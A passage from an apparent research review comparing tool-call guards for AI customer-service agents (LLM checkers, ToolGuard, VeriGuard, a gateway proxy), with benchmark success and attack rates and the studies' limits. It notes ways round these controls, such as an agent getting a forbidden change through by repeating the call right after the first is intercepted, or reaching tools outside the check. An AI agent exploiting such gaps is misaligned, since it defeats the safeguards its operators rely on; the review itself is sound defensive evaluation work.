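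The tests simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose from 42 to 62 percent on average. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the policy prescribes long sequences of steps. The gain for the shop was not statistically significant.

For the airline, Kang and colleagues also ran ToolGuard, a rival system that checks tool calls with fixed code. The table shows average success over single attempts.

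| Check | Tasks where the agent had to avoid a forbidden change | Tasks where it had to complete a permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Fixed code | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| Second language model | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The fixed code prevented almost as many forbidden changes as the second model, but it halved the success rate on permitted ones. On the stricter measure, which requires success in all four attempts, it matched the unguarded agent on permitted changes. Both succeeded 19.2 percent of the time.

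The second model costs about $0.40 per conversation and is a weaker barrier than a fixed rule at the gateway. The system intercepts only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an agent can get the change through by immediately repeating the call. If the checker fails, the agent continues without it. A company that wants to block every $700 refund therefore still needs the fixed rule.

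*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the policy in advance as Python code, and a verification program tries to prove that the code satisfies a set of constraints. When the agent acts, a model extracts the facts the policy needs, and the code makes the decision.

On a benchmark of attacks, VeriGuard lowered the average success rate from between 50 and 64 percent to zero for all four agent models. Asking a model directly whether each action complied also stopped every attack, but it interfered more with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, agents completed 63.3 percent of tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2 percent under the direct check. The proof doesn't cover the extraction of facts, so correct code can still make a wrong decision if the model extracts a fact incorrectly. A gateway that reads the amount directly from a tool call avoids that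 step.

In the same experiments, agents completed more tasks when the enforcement point explained the violation. When it blocked the tool call and returned nothing, agents completed 44.6 percent of tasks and no attack succeeded. When it explained the violation and asked for a new plan without blocking the call, agents completed 62.1 percent of tasks, but 11.9 percent of attacks succeeded. When it did both, agents completed 63.3 percent of tasks and no attack succeeded. The Redpanda proxy returns an error without a reason, which keeps its policies private but may make it harder for agents to recover.

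### Conditions that the tests left out

None of these experiments used production traffic. Researchers either ran agents against mock or simulated systems or replayed recorded calls. Redpanda runs its product in production but reports no results from it. Other developers have published designs without measurements. For example, in *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a runtime that checks permissions before each tool call, and they acknowledge that they have not measured its accuracy, delay or effect on completed tasks.

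The tests of tool-call checks also assumed complete mediation, meaning that every tool call passes through the check, so the published attack rates don't apply to an agent that can reach its tools another way. The tests didn't include the newest models either. The most recent agent model named in these studies is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and a more capable agent might infer more from permitted data.

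Researchers or language models wrote the policies, never a company's ordinary administrators. Suresh and Gao based theirs on the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions, but most administrators don't have a complete list of the tasks their agents will face. Suresh and Gao did finalize their AgentDojo policies before the tests began, so they couldn't adjust the rules to the results. Even these experts made mistakes. Their analysis program found that two rules in one of their policies conflicted, so no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer.

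Most of the results also come from the people who built the system being tested. Two of the papers include a new test of a competitor's system. One is the ToolGuard comparison. In the other, Suresh and Gao ran Progent, which generates its policies with a model, on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.0 percent of tasks under Progent and 78.4 percent under Suresh and Gao's own system. A team with no system of its own would be better placed to make such comparisons.
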